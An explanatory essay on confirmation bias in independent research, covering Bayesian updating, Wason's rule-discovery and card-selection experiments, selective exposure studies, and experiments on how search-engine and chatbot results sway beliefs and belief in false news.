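# Confirmation bias and independent research: what the evidence shows, whether debiasing works, and when to rely on others

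## What is confirmation bias, and what would unbiased research look like?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weigh or remember evidence in ways that favour a belief or hypothesis one already has. Psychologists have run experiments on it since about 1960. It especially matters for people who research a question themselves, because they choose what to read, judge how good it is and decide when they have read enough, usually with nobody checking. In *Confirmation Bias*, a long review of the experiments, Nickerson (1998) used the term as a "generic concept" for several more specific errors, and reserved it mainly for selectivity that people do not notice in themselves. Someone with confirmation bias thinks they are being fair, unlike an attorney who knowingly presents one side of a case.

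In 1983 Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom pointed out, in *Hypothesis Evaluation From a Bayesian Perspective*, that psychologists had used the term "confirmation bias" for several distinct phenomena, some of which might not be biases. Asking whether people have confirmation bias therefore tends to produce a muddled answer. It works better to follow a single inquiry and ask what can go wrong at each step.

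### The steps of an inquiry

Suppose someone who eats eggs every day wants to know whether this is bad for her heart, and suspects that it isn't. She has to frame a question, search, judge what she finds, update her belief, and at some point stop. McKenzie's handbook chapter *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation* divides the process into the broader stages of generating, testing and evaluating a hypothesis. *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking* (Lopez‐Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2025) locates the trouble with online health searches in how people word their queries, choose what to read, and respond to anything unwelcome.

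A query usually has a hypothesis built into it. "Are eggs safe to eat every day?" is an example of the positive test strategy, which means testing a hypothesis by examining cases where it predicts the answer "yes". Klayman and Ha (1987) analysed this strategy in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. Lopez‐Lopez and colleagues give "is chemotherapy dangerous?" as another example, and note that search engines tend to return confirming pages for such queries even when nothing in the ranking favours the user's beliefs. The strategy can be sound, and it is often the quickest way to find out that a hypothesis about something rare is wrong. The error at this step is to consider only one hypothesis. Someone who never asks what they would expect to read if eggs were harmful can't tell whether a reassuring article is evidence that eggs are safe.

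When she chooses between search results, the danger is selective exposure, which means choosing material that agrees with one's view over material that does not. Once she is reading, the danger is biased assimilation, which means rating evidence as stronger when it agrees with one's view. The related term myside bias describes people producing and judging arguments in ways that favour their own position. Nickerson cites an experiment by David Perkins and colleagues in which people could give reasons against their own view when explicitly asked, but didn't do so spontaneously. This suggests that they lacked the inclination rather than the ability.

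The wish to reach a particular conclusion can distort any of these steps, which is called motivated reasoning. She has such a motive if she loves eggs and dreads giving them up, rather than merely believing they are fine because she remembers reading it somewhere. Kunda (1990) argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only to the extent that they can construct seemingly reasonable justifications for them. People can also favour a hypothesis without such a wish. *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research* (Oeberst and Imhoff, 2023) lists many experiments in which they did so although they had no stake in whether it was true.

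A researcher updates badly when she keeps a belief after the reasons for it no longer hold (belief perseverance), or when she remembers the evidence as more favourable to her belief than it was. Deanna Kuhn, whose work Nickerson summarises, found that people asked to recall their theory and the evidence for it tended to remember the two as fitting together better than they had. When two groups see the same evidence and their views move further apart, psychologists call it attitude polarization.

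The remaining step is deciding when to stop. People naturally stop when they feel sure, but that feeling may come from the earlier errors. In Peter Wason's 1960 rule-guessing experiment, volunteers could test as often as they liked, yet most announced a wrong rule with high confidence. She might also stop by asking her doctor and accepting the answer. That is deference, adopting a belief because a source holds it, without settling the question by one's own assessment of the evidence. She is unlikely to suspect herself of any of these errors because of the bias blind spot, the tendency to rate oneself as less biased than other people.

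### Bayes' rule as the benchmark

To call any of these habits a bias, researchers need a standard for what an unbiased person would have concluded from the same material. The usual one is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, which Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, sets out in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, written here as odds, so 80% becomes 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 has no bearing on the claim.

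Suppose the egg eater starts with odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, that daily eggs are harmless. She then reads a study that found more heart disease among daily egg eaters, and suppose this finding is three times as likely if her claim is false as if it is true. The likelihood ratio is 1/3, so her odds should fall to 4 × 1/3, or 4 to 3, which is a probability of 57%. She should still think eggs are more likely harmless than not. A second, independent study with equally strong evidence against her claim would lower her odds to 4 to 9, or 31%.

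It shouldn't matter which study she reads first, since multiplication gives the same result in any order, but in practice it does. Nickerson describes an experiment by Peterson and DuCharme (1967) in which people watched a sequence of coloured chips and estimated which of two urns it came from. The first 30 chips favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other, so after 60 the evidence was exactly balanced. People still leaned towards the urn that the first 30 had favoured.

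Giving weight to a prior is legitimate, but the effects look like bias to an onlooker. Suppose her neighbour starts at odds of 1 to 4 and reads the same study. He ends at 1 to 12, or 8%, and they still disagree although neither has made a mistake. The gap between two people can even widen. In an example of Kahan's about climate change, two imaginary subjects both treat a study's result as three times as likely if humans are the cause. One subject's confidence in human causation rises from 67% to 86%, and the other's from 1% to 3%. The gap between them grows from 66 points to 83, although both gave the evidence identical weight.

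The reasoning goes wrong when the prior also sets the likelihood ratio. Suppose the egg eater decides that, since eggs are almost certainly fine, a study that found otherwise must be a bad one. She gives it a ratio of 1 and stays at 80%. Or suppose she reads an article that has no bearing either way, feels that it fits her view, and counts it as 4 to 1 in favour because that is how sure she already was. She is now at 16 to 1, or 94%, without having received any evidence. In both cases she has counted her prior twice, first as her starting belief and again in her judgement of the evidence.

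Kahan calls this double counting confirmation bias, and he points out that someone who does it will fail to correct a mistaken belief even when given valid evidence against it. He grants that it is consistent with Bayes' theorem, which covers how to use a likelihood ratio but not how to arrive at one. He objects that it does not lead towards the truth. He adds that it might still be a sensible policy, depending on whether the benefit of correcting a mistake outweighs the effort of assessing each new item independently.

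An observer can't always tell whether someone is weighing a prior or counting it twice. In McKenzie's example, a stranger tells you that the Earth is cone-shaped. You may reasonably dismiss the report instead of revising your view of the Earth, and in that case your prior does affect how much you should trust the source.

Collecting one-sided evidence is a separate matter, and strictly speaking it becomes an error only when the evidence is judged. Suppose the egg eater reads three independent, reassuring articles. If she had picked them blindly, each might be three times as likely to be reassuring if eggs are harmless as if they are not, and together they would take her from 4 to 1 up to 108 to 1, which is over 99%. But she typed in "why eggs are good for you". Suppose a search like that turns up a reassuring article 90% of the time if eggs are harmless and 75% of the time if they are not.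 Each article then multiplies her odds by only 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, and the three together take her to about 7 to 1, or 87%. McKenzie, following Klayman, concludes that, in general, a lopsided search wastes effort but produces no confirmation bias, as long as the searcher allows for it when evaluating the results. To do that, she has to know how lopsided her search was, and she usually won't.

In the laboratory, experimenters can measure the size of the error by telling people the likelihoods. One task that McKenzie describes involves an imaginary planet with equal numbers of two creatures, Gloms and Fizos, where 10% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos wear hula hoops. Suppose you think a creature is a Glom and ask whether it wears one. By Bayes' rule, a "no" should raise your confidence from 50% to 64%, and a "yes" should cut it to 17%. When Slowiaczek and colleagues (1992) posed a problem with likelihoods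 like these, people answered 62% and 27%. They got the confirming answer almost exactly right but gave the disconfirming one too little weight. This ten-point error is a real bias towards the hypothesis under test, but people were far from ignoring the contrary evidence.

When people aren't given the likelihoods, as when they read about eggs, it is much harder to show that they have erred. Bayes' rule also doesn't specify what evidence to look for, and even the benchmark for that choice is disputed. In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) argue from a mathematical model that choosing sources close to one's existing view can minimise the expected error.

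### Reading the studies

Many of the experiments in this field test some form of debiasing, meaning any training, prompt or procedure meant to reduce a systematic error of judgement. If a teacher tests 40 students for bias before and after a course and their scores improve, the course may be the reason. But the students have also had practice at the test, and those who did badly the first time through bad luck will tend to score closer to their usual level the second time. The teacher can account for both effects with a control group, made up of half the students, chosen at random, who skip the course but take both tests. Practice and luck should affect the two groups about equally, so the difference between them is what the course added.

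Before-and-after questions have another weakness when the subject is a contentious belief. Kahan notes that people who have just told a researcher their opinion may feel bound to deny that the evidence they then read influenced them. Comparing separate groups avoids that problem too. But even a good control group shows only that training worked on the test the researchers used, not that the effect transfers to different tasks or settings.

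Researchers use different tests with different scales, so they convert their results into effect sizes to compare them. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. A *d* of 0.5 means the group averages differ by half a standard deviation. Hedges' *g* is *d* corrected for its tendency to exaggerate effects in small samples; with more than about 20 people, the two hardly differ.

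By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these values arbitrary and notes that a reliable reduction in suicides would matter a great deal even at 0.1. He also describes a more intuitive way to read *d*, as the chance that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other. If scores follow a normal curve, that chance is about 56% for a *d* of 0.2, 64% for 0.5 and 71% for 0.8, with 50% meaning no effect. So even after a "large" improvement from training, a random untrained person would outscore a random trained person nearly three times in ten.

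The correlation *r* describes how closely two measures go together, for example scores on an intelligence test and scores on a test of bias. It runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. An *r* of 0.5 means a share of 25%, and an *r* of 0.1 means 1%.

Scientists can make the egg eater's errors too. A psychologist who tries ten analyses and reports only the one that worked has collected one-sided evidence and made no allowance for it. The standard remedy is preregistration, in which researchers write down their hypotheses, measurements and analysis plan before they see any data. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* (Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) describes preregistration as a main reform for counteracting confirmation bias in the social and behavioural sciences.

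The evidence that preregistration changes results is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related ones that were not preregistered, and found neither a lower share of positive results nor smaller effects in the preregistered studies. By contrast, *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) cites research on parapsychology, where an early form of the registered report yielded fewer significant results than ordinary journal articles did. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing the study before anyone has seen the outcome, so neither authors nor editors can select for positive results. A plan that researchers only file with a registry leaves more room for such selection, which may be why the two comparisons differ. A preregistered study deserves some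 extra credit, but how much depends on whether the researchers kept to the plan and whether a journal would have published a null result.

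## Do people look for evidence against their own ideas?

People rarely set out to prove themselves wrong. In the best-known experiments on how people test ideas, most volunteers checked only cases that they expected to fit their idea. Checking such cases can be sound, so it is harder to say what the volunteers did wrong than many psychologists assumed when they took the results as plain evidence of confirmation bias.

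### Guessing the rule behind 2, 4, 6

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) describes an experiment with 29 psychology undergraduates. Wason told each student that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, the student wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for choosing each, and Wason said whether each set followed it. Students wrote down their answer when they felt highly confident. If it was wrong, he told them and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

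The rule was that the numbers increase. Six of the 29 students got it right at their first announcement. Twenty-two announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers go up in twos, and one never announced a rule. Before announcing anything, the successful six had tried eight sets of numbers on average, compared with fewer than four for the 22 who were wrong, and far more of their sets contradicted guesses they had already written down. One of the six first guessed even numbers that rise in twos. She then tried 2, 6, 10, then 6, 4, 2 (which broke the rule), then 2, 6, 8, and dropped one feature of her guess after another until only "ascending numbers" was left, which took her nine minutes.

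Another student announced that you add two each time. Told that this was wrong, she announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. Her third rule was that you add the difference between the first two numbers to the second to get the third. The last two rules allow exactly the same sets of numbers, but she seems to have thought they were different. Between announcements she tried sets such as 7, 11, 15 "to test this theory", and she gave up after 45 minutes.

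Ten of the 22 people whose first announcement was wrong got the rule right on their second, so for many of them, being told they were wrong was enough. As Wason pointed out, nobody tells us this in real life.

There are milder ways to read the result. The numbers 2, 4, 6 readily suggest a rule about twos, and Wason had asked the students to use as few sets as possible, which can't have encouraged thorough testing. He conceded that they may have been thinking of the number-series puzzles in intelligence tests, which have only one right answer. Nickerson relates Wetherick's 1962 objection that a set of numbers doesn't show what the person who proposed it was trying to do. Someone who tries 3, 5, 7 may be hoping to confirm "goes up by two" or trying to rule out "even numbers". Wason replied with more data showing that some volunteers understood how to rule out a hypothesis but many did not.

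### When positive tests work

Klayman and Ha had a deeper objection. They argued that the students were using the positive test strategy, which means testing sets they expected to fit their guess, and that it failed because their guesses were narrower than Wason's rule. A student who thinks the rule is "goes up by two" might test 10, 12, 14. Every set that goes up by two also increases, so Wason would always say yes, and she would never find out from such tests that she is wrong. A negative test is a set that she expects not to fit, such as 2, 4, 7. Wason would say yes to that as well, which would show her that her guess is wrong.

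Suppose the rule had been "consecutive even numbers". The positive test 1, 3, 5 would get a "no" and refute her hypothesis at once. Negative tests would be useless, because any set that doesn't go up by two would get the "no" she expected. So the philosopher Karl Popper's advice to try to falsify your ideas, which inspired much of this research, means running whichever test is most likely to prove you wrong, whether it is positive or negative.

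Outside a puzzle, people don't know how their guess relates to the truth, but they can still work out which type of test is more likely to show that it is wrong. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 people in a village have a rare illness. A doctor's hypothesis about who gets it also picks out 20 people, but only 10 of them are ill. If she examines one of her 20 at random, she has a 10 in 20 chance of finding a healthy person, which would refute the hypothesis. If she examines one of the other 980, her chance of finding someone ill, which would also refute it, is 10 in 980, or about 1%. She would have to examine more than 60 of them to have an even chance of finding someone ill.

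The reason is simple. When a hypothesis covers as many cases as the truth does, the number of cases it wrongly includes equals the number it wrongly leaves out, here 10 of each. But the first 10 are hiding among 20 people and the other 10 among 980. If *p* is the share of all cases that the truth covers, then:

chance that a positive test refutes = chance that a negative test refutes × (1 − *p*) / *p*

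With *p* at 2%, the multiplier is 49. The two tests are equally good when *p* is 50%, and above that negative tests are better. Klayman and Ha think *p* is well below 50% for most of what people investigate, partly because we tend to ask about whatever is unusual. If 80% of people had some disease, researchers would try to explain why the other 20% were immune.

The calculation assumes that the hypothesis is about the right size, and it can go badly wrong if it isn't. Suppose a man blames red wine for his headaches, but any kind of alcohol causes them. Every glass of red wine will seem to prove him right, and testing red wine more carefully won't help him. The student who thinks that the numbers go up by two has the same problem.

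The man with headaches can find his mistake in a way the student couldn't. The other half of the positive test strategy is to start from cases where the thing is known to have happened and check whether the hypothesis covers them. The doctor can check whether the 20 people who are ill fit her hypothesis. Half of them don't, so checking any one of them also has a 50% chance of refuting it, and she can find the people she wrongly left out without checking the other 980. The man can write down what he drank before each headache, and eventually the list will include a beer. Wason's students had only one known case to start from, the 2, 4, 6 that he gave them.

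The best test also depends on which mistake is worse. An employer who mostly fears hiring incompetent people should check the people she thought were competent. A health service that fears missing cases of an infectious disease should re-examine people it declared healthy. Sometimes only one sort of test is available. A university can see how the students it admitted turned out, but it learns little about the ones it rejected, so it may never discover that its criteria are too narrow.

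In a 1980 experiment that Klayman and Ha describe, Tweney and colleagues repeated the 2-4-6 task but labeled each set DAX or MED instead of answering yes or no. Increasing sets were DAX and all others were MED. Volunteers ran even fewer negative tests than usual, yet they solved the problem far more often. They treated DAX and MED as two separate rules and ran positive tests on each. The result suggests a simple remedy, since looking for evidence for a rival idea seems easier than looking for evidence against your own.

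Klayman and Ha think that people use positive tests by default, not because they have worked any of this out. They also think that the habit does little harm in the conditions people usually face.

### Questions for an extravert

The answers in Wason's task were at least informative, but people can also ask questions whose answers would be much the same whether or not their hypothesis is true. Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, seemed to find people doing this. They asked 58 women at the University of Minnesota to prepare to interview a stranger and find out how well the stranger fitted a description. Some women had a description of a typical extravert, and others had one of a typical introvert. Each chose 12 questions from a list of 26. A panel of student judges classed 11 of the 26 as questions one would normally put to a known extravert, such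 as how she would liven up a party, 10 as questions for a known introvert, such as what she dislikes about loud parties, and 5 as neutral.

Women who were testing whether a stranger was an extravert chose more of the extravert questions, and women who were testing whether she was an introvert chose more of the introvert ones. Snyder and Swann tried to eliminate this tendency by telling some volunteers that only 7 of the 30 members of the stranger's sorority were extraverts, and others that 23 were. The volunteers understood the difference, but it had no effect on their questions. Offering $25 for the most revealing set of questions had no effect either. Only two of the 30 women competing for the money chose equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions.

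The choice of questions made the answers seem to support the interviewer's hypothesis. When 40 volunteers carried out their interviews, 12 judges listened to recordings of the answers alone, without knowing what the interviewer had been testing. The judges rated the people interviewed as possible extraverts as more extraverted, confident, poised and energetic than those interviewed as possible introverts.

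The study's weakness is its list of questions. Twenty-one of the 26 more or less assumed the answer, and some of the neutral ones, such as which charities the person gives to, were barely relevant. Klayman and Ha note that introverts and extraverts who are asked how they would liven up a party accept the premise and answer in similar ways. They attribute the error to volunteers mistaking uninformative questions for informative ones, not to positive testing itself. A leading question can also mislead people who overhear it. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, argue that listeners assume the questioner had some grounds for asking.

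Later experimenters offered better lists of questions. In several studies that Klayman and Ha cite, volunteers chose questions that could distinguish introverts from extroverts reasonably well. They still preferred questions to which "yes" would support the hypothesis, so they would ask a suspected introvert whether she was shy rather than whether she was outgoing. This is a much smaller failing than the one Snyder and Swann reported, but it can still mislead. Nickerson points to studies in which people tended to agree with whatever the questioner seemed to believe. A shy person and a merely polite one may both say yes to "Are you shy?", and an interviewer who doesn't allow for this will put too much weight on the answer.

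### Four cards and the value of information

Wason's other famous puzzle, which he introduced in 1966 and developed in 1968, has the lowest success rate of any of these tasks. Volunteers see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Volunteers must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card's letter is a vowel, then its number is even.

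The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 2 is irrelevant because the rule allows both vowels and consonants to have even numbers behind them. *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) cites figures from 1970 in which 46% of volunteers chose A and 2, 33% chose A alone, and 4% chose A and 7.

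People do much better when the rule is familiar. Klayman and Ha describe a version set in a bar, where anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Far more volunteers see that they should check the beer drinkers and the people under 19, and not the older customers. Groups who discuss the original problem also do better than people working alone. So people have the ability at least some of the time, but the abstract version fails to bring it out. One reason may be that "if" in ordinary speech often means "if and only if", in which case the 2 would matter.

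Oaksford and Chater went further and argued that choosing A and 2 is a reasonable way to investigate the world. Their example is the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people sick. You could question four people: one who has eaten tripe (the A card), one who hasn't (K), one who feels sick (2) and one who feels well (7). Common sense suggests asking the tripe eater how he feels, and perhaps asking the sick person what he ate. Hardly anyone would ask healthy people whether they had recently eaten tripe, although a healthy tripe eater would refute the hypothesis.

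To turn this into mathematics they borrowed a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

uncertainty = −Σ P(H) × log₂ P(H)

The sum is over the competing hypotheses H. Someone who is evenly torn between two hypotheses has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and someone who is sure has 0. The value of questioning a person is how much you expect the answer to reduce your uncertainty.

Suppose you think "tripe always makes people sick" and "tripe makes no difference" are equally likely, which means you have 1 bit of uncertainty. Suppose also that 10% of people have eaten tripe, and that 10% of those who haven't feel sick anyway. You ask a tripe eater how he feels. He will certainly feel sick if the first hypothesis is true and has a 10% chance of feeling sick if the second is, so the probability that he says "sick" is 55%. That answer would raise your confidence in the first hypothesis from 50% to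 91% and leave you with 0.44 bits of uncertainty. If he says "fine", the first hypothesis is false and you have no uncertainty left. On average you will be left with 0.55 × 0.44, or 0.24 bits, so you can expect to gain 0.76 bits. The table gives the same calculation for all four people, and repeats it for a world where both tripe and sickness are much more common.

| Person you question | Card | Expected gain if both are rare (10%) | Expected gain if both are common (50%) |
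|---|---|---|---|
| Has eaten tripe | A | 0.76 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Feels sick | 2 | 0.16 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Feels well | 7 | 0.05 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Hasn't eaten tripe | K | 0 | 0 |

When both are rare, the most useful people to question are those who correspond to A, then those who correspond to 2, and these are the cards volunteers choose. When both are common, the best cards are A and 7, the logician's answer. The account therefore depends on what Oaksford and Chater call the rarity assumption, that the things people form hypotheses about are usually uncommon. Klayman and Ha gave a similar reason for thinking that positive tests usually work.

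A serious objection is that the puzzle concerns four particular cards. Nickerson distinguishes between asking whether a rule holds for the cards on the table and asking how to investigate such a rule in general. Volunteers who take the puzzle in the first way should choose A and 7, regardless of how rare vowels are. At best, Oaksford and Chater have shown that people apply a sensible everyday habit to a puzzle where it gives the wrong answer.

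Evans and Over argued that the model used the wrong measure of information and didn't fit some of the data, and Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis gives the same answer as logic. Oaksford and Chater answered both criticisms in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), with a modified model. In a later review, *Optimal data selection*, they concluded that some version of their account was still the best available.

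*50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) summarises a meta-analysis of 228 experiments by Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Philip Johnson-Laird. They concluded that people's intuitions pick out the cards that match the rule, and that only deliberation leads people to look for counterexamples. They also rejected 14 of 15 later theories, including Oaksford and Chater's. *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020) records critics' reply that Ragni's own model often fails to fit the data. Nobody disputes that most people overlook the 7, but after more than fifty years researchers still disagree on what this implies about people's rationality.

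### Choosing what to read

People choosing a face-down card can't see the answer on its back, but they can often tell from an article's title or publisher which side it supports, and that makes selective exposure possible.

In a typical experiment, volunteers give their opinion on an issue, look through a list of articles for and against it, and choose which ones to read. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, a 2009 meta-analysis by William Hart, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues, pooled 91 such studies with nearly 8,000 participants. On average, people preferred material that agreed with them (*d* = 0.36). By the usual conversion, this means odds of about 1.9 to 1, so someone choosing between an article that agreed with them and one that disagreed would pick the first about two times in three.

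The preference varied a lot around this average. It was stronger when the issue touched on people's values, when they held their view with conviction, and when they were closed-minded by temperament. It was weaker when the available material was of poor quality and when people were confident that they were right. Hart and colleagues suggest that people choose agreeable reading partly to defend themselves, and that confident people have less need to.

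The preference reversed when the opposing material was useful for something people were trying to do. Someone preparing for a debate, for example, has a reason to read the other side's best arguments. The reversal suggests that whether people doing their own research look for opposing evidence depends heavily on what they want from their reading. Someone who wants to be able to answer critics will seek out their arguments, though she may then read them only to find holes.

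Some of the 0.36 may not be bias. People who think a claim is probably true have some reason to expect articles supporting it to be more accurate, and could pick them for that reason alone. But if people were only looking for accuracy, the links with values and closed-mindedness would be hard to explain.

Laboratory volunteers choose from a short list that an experimenter has balanced. Researchers who track what people read on their own computers find a weaker preference for sources that share the reader's views. In *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2011), the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured how conservative the audience of each American news site was. The average conservative used sites whose audience was about 61% conservative, compared with about 53% for the average liberal. This gap of 7.5 percentage points would have been 100 if the two groups had never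 visited the same sites. It was smaller than the gap for people's contact with their neighbours, colleagues or relatives.

Andrew Guess found something similar in *(Almost) Everything in Moderation* (2021), using records of Americans' browsing from 2015 and 2016. Most people's news reading was fairly moderate whatever their politics. The distributions of Democrats' and Republicans' reading overlapped by nearly 65% in 2015 and roughly 50% in 2016. A small group of partisans accounted for a disproportionate share of the traffic to strongly slanted sites. Seth Flaxman, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao studied 50,000 American news readers and found that people did most of their online news reading by going straight to the home pages of their favourite outlets, usually mainstream ones.

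R. Kelly Garrett's *Echo Chambers Online?* (2009) comes closest to combining the two kinds of study. Garrett recruited 727 readers of two partisan news sites and recorded which stories they opened and how long they spent on them. Readers were more likely to open a story if they expected it to support their opinions, but only marginally less likely to open one they expected to challenge them. They showed no sign of abandoning challenging stories once they had opened them. Because they already read partisan sites, one might have expected them to be especially averse to the other side.

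The laboratory preference for agreeable information also appears in real reading, but for most people habit and the large mainstream sites that everyone uses weaken it. This is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, tracking software mostly records which sites people visit, so it can miss someone who reads only the agreeable articles on a balanced site. Second, most news reading isn't research. Someone who opens a news site's home page sees whatever the editors put there, but someone who wants to know whether eggs are bad for her picks her sources one at a time, often from a list of titles that reveal their conclusions. Her choice is more like the one in the laboratory, so the two-to-one preference found there is probably the better guide to what she will do.

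## Do online searches lead people to accurate beliefs?

Someone who searches for "egg health benefits" gets different pages from someone who searches for "egg health risks". Even without selective exposure, two people who each read everything on their first page of results can therefore come away with opposite views. How often this happens depends on what people type and how much the results sway them.

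### What people type

Leung and Urminsky (2025) reported 21 studies with 9,906 participants in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. They argue that people word their searches to fit what they already believe and that search engines return pages matching that wording, so people's beliefs change less than they should.

In the first study, 768 people gave their beliefs on six subjects, such as the health effects of caffeine and the future of gas prices, and wrote down what they would type into Google to learn more. An assistant who didn't know what the researchers expected rated which way each search term leaned. People's beliefs predicted the direction of their terms on every subject, but only weakly (*r* between 0.13 and 0.24). The link was stronger (*r* = 0.34) when 713 other people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure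 about, but belief still accounted for only about 12% of the variation in search terms. Most terms in the first study were neutral, and the share that leaned one way or the other ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus.

In the studies that asked, only 5% to 11% of people said they had chosen a search term to confirm what they already believed, and excluding them hardly changed the results. Some people won't admit to this motive or won't notice it, but the answers fit Klayman and Ha's view that people run positive tests by default.

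### How far the results sway people

Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and then asked their opinion. The two groups ended with different beliefs on all six subjects, with effect sizes from 0.29 for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. The difference came from the pages people saw rather than the wording of the search terms. When 251 other people saw identical results under three different caffeine terms, their beliefs did not differ by term.

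The effect carried over to the choice of a drink. After 346 Dutch undergraduates searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, they chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% took the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

Search results also swayed people who had chosen the subject and search term themselves. In one study, 674 people typed their own query about a food or drink into a custom search engine. Whatever they typed, it showed them Google's results for either the "health benefits" or the "health risks" of that item. Those who saw the benefits results rated its healthiness 4.30 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw the risks results. The paper reports this difference as a *d* of 1.97, which would be a very large effect, but that can't be right. The reported test statistic (*t*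 = 4.51) implies a *d* of about 0.35, and 1.97 is close to the standard deviation, which the paper probably printed by mistake.

ChatGPT had much the same effect as Google. Another 774 people read answers that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had given to opposite queries on four of the subjects. The answers mentioned the other side, but people's beliefs still differed depending on which query's answer they had read, with a *d* of about 0.5 for gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. The paper gives a *d* of 0.1 for caffeine but also reports that the difference was highly significant, which would require a *d* of about 0.5 in a group of that size.

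Randomly assigning search terms exaggerates their effect in ordinary searching, because most people choose fairly neutral ones. In one study, 751 people rated their belief about caffeine, wrote a search term, searched, and rated their belief again. Half searched with their own term and half with "caffeine health benefits and risks". Two people who started one point apart on the seven-point scale typically ended 0.64 points apart after using their own terms and 0.55 points apart after using the balanced one. Most of the disagreement remained even after a balanced search, so people's choice of words can't have been the main reason for it. The researchers estimated that the slant of people's terms explained only about 0.045 of the 0.64 points.

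Even this small difference is in doubt. Leung and Urminsky report it as 0.14 and statistically significant, but 0.64 minus 0.55 is 0.09, and a difference that size could easily arise by chance with this many people. People who keep a belief after searching are also not necessarily biased, since they should give some weight to their priors.

All these studies measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. Caffeine has both benefits and risks, so no point on the scale is correct.

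### Widening the search

Searching a second time may not correct for a one-sided first search. Leung and Urminsky had 130 people search for the health effects of caffeine, and half of them ran a second search before giving their final opinion. The second search didn't weaken the correlation between people's first and last beliefs (*r* = 0.73 with two searches and 0.58 with one). The evidence is weak, with only about 65 people in each group, but it doesn't suggest that people notice one-sided results and correct for them.

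Prompting people to consider the opposite search helped more. The researchers had 431 people search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, and asked them how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite term. The two groups' beliefs were 1.67 points apart when the question came after people had given their opinions, but 0.87 points apart when it came before the search, so the prompt removed about half of the effect. Searching for a balanced term also helps. In the Google experiment on caffeine, people who searched for both benefits and risks ended up at 4.43, between the 5.06 of those who searched for benefits and the 3.51 of those who searched for risks.

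Search engines could also broaden the results people see. Leung and Urminsky had 770 people research how thinking abilities change with age, using the researchers' own search engine. Half saw results for the term they had typed, and half saw a mixture of results favouring each side. Those who saw the mixture ended with a more positive view of ageing minds (3.88 compared with 3.28). In another experiment, with 793 people, the researchers compared a chatbot instructed to give the most relevant answer with one instructed to give a balanced answer. The balanced chatbot also produced more positive views (3.98 compared with 3.40). In both experiments, people found the broader material just as useful and relevant.

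This suggests that people don't resist wider results, at least on subjects where few of them have strong feelings. But the experiments show only that opinions moved in a favourable direction. Whether they moved towards the truth depends on how well minds really age, which the researchers didn't try to settle.

### Checking a news story

Accuracy is easier to judge when people check a news story that is either true or false. Schools, governments and social media companies often advise people to search online when they doubt a story. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments that tested this advice with Americans between late 2019 and late 2021.

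The researchers picked popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites across the political spectrum and sent them to participants, usually within two or three days of publication. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the right answer. Participants could say that an article was true, that it was false or misleading, or that they couldn't tell.

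In the first experiment, about 30% of people who were not encouraged to search online rated a false article as true. The figure was 5.7 percentage points higher among people the researchers encouraged to search. In the next three experiments, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Searching raised belief in false articles by 7.1 points in the first of these and by 6.6 points in the second, in which new participants judged the same articles several months later. The third used articles about COVID-19 in June 2020, when reliable outlets were covering the subject heavily, and searching raised belief in the false ones by 6.7 points.

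In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rejected a false article switched to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly accepted it switched to "false". The before-and-after experiments had no control group that thought again without searching, but the first and fifth experiments compared separate groups and also found that searching increased belief in false articles. The increase was largest in the fifth, at 10.7 points, probably because the researchers could check that people had searched.

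Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. In those two, searching seems to have made people more willing to believe whatever they had just read. In the other three, belief in true articles rose by only 2 to 5 points, less than belief in false ones, so searching left people slightly worse at telling true articles from false ones. The clearest benefit was for true stories from low-quality sites, which people might otherwise have dismissed because of the publisher. Searching raised belief in these by 23 points in the fifth experiment.

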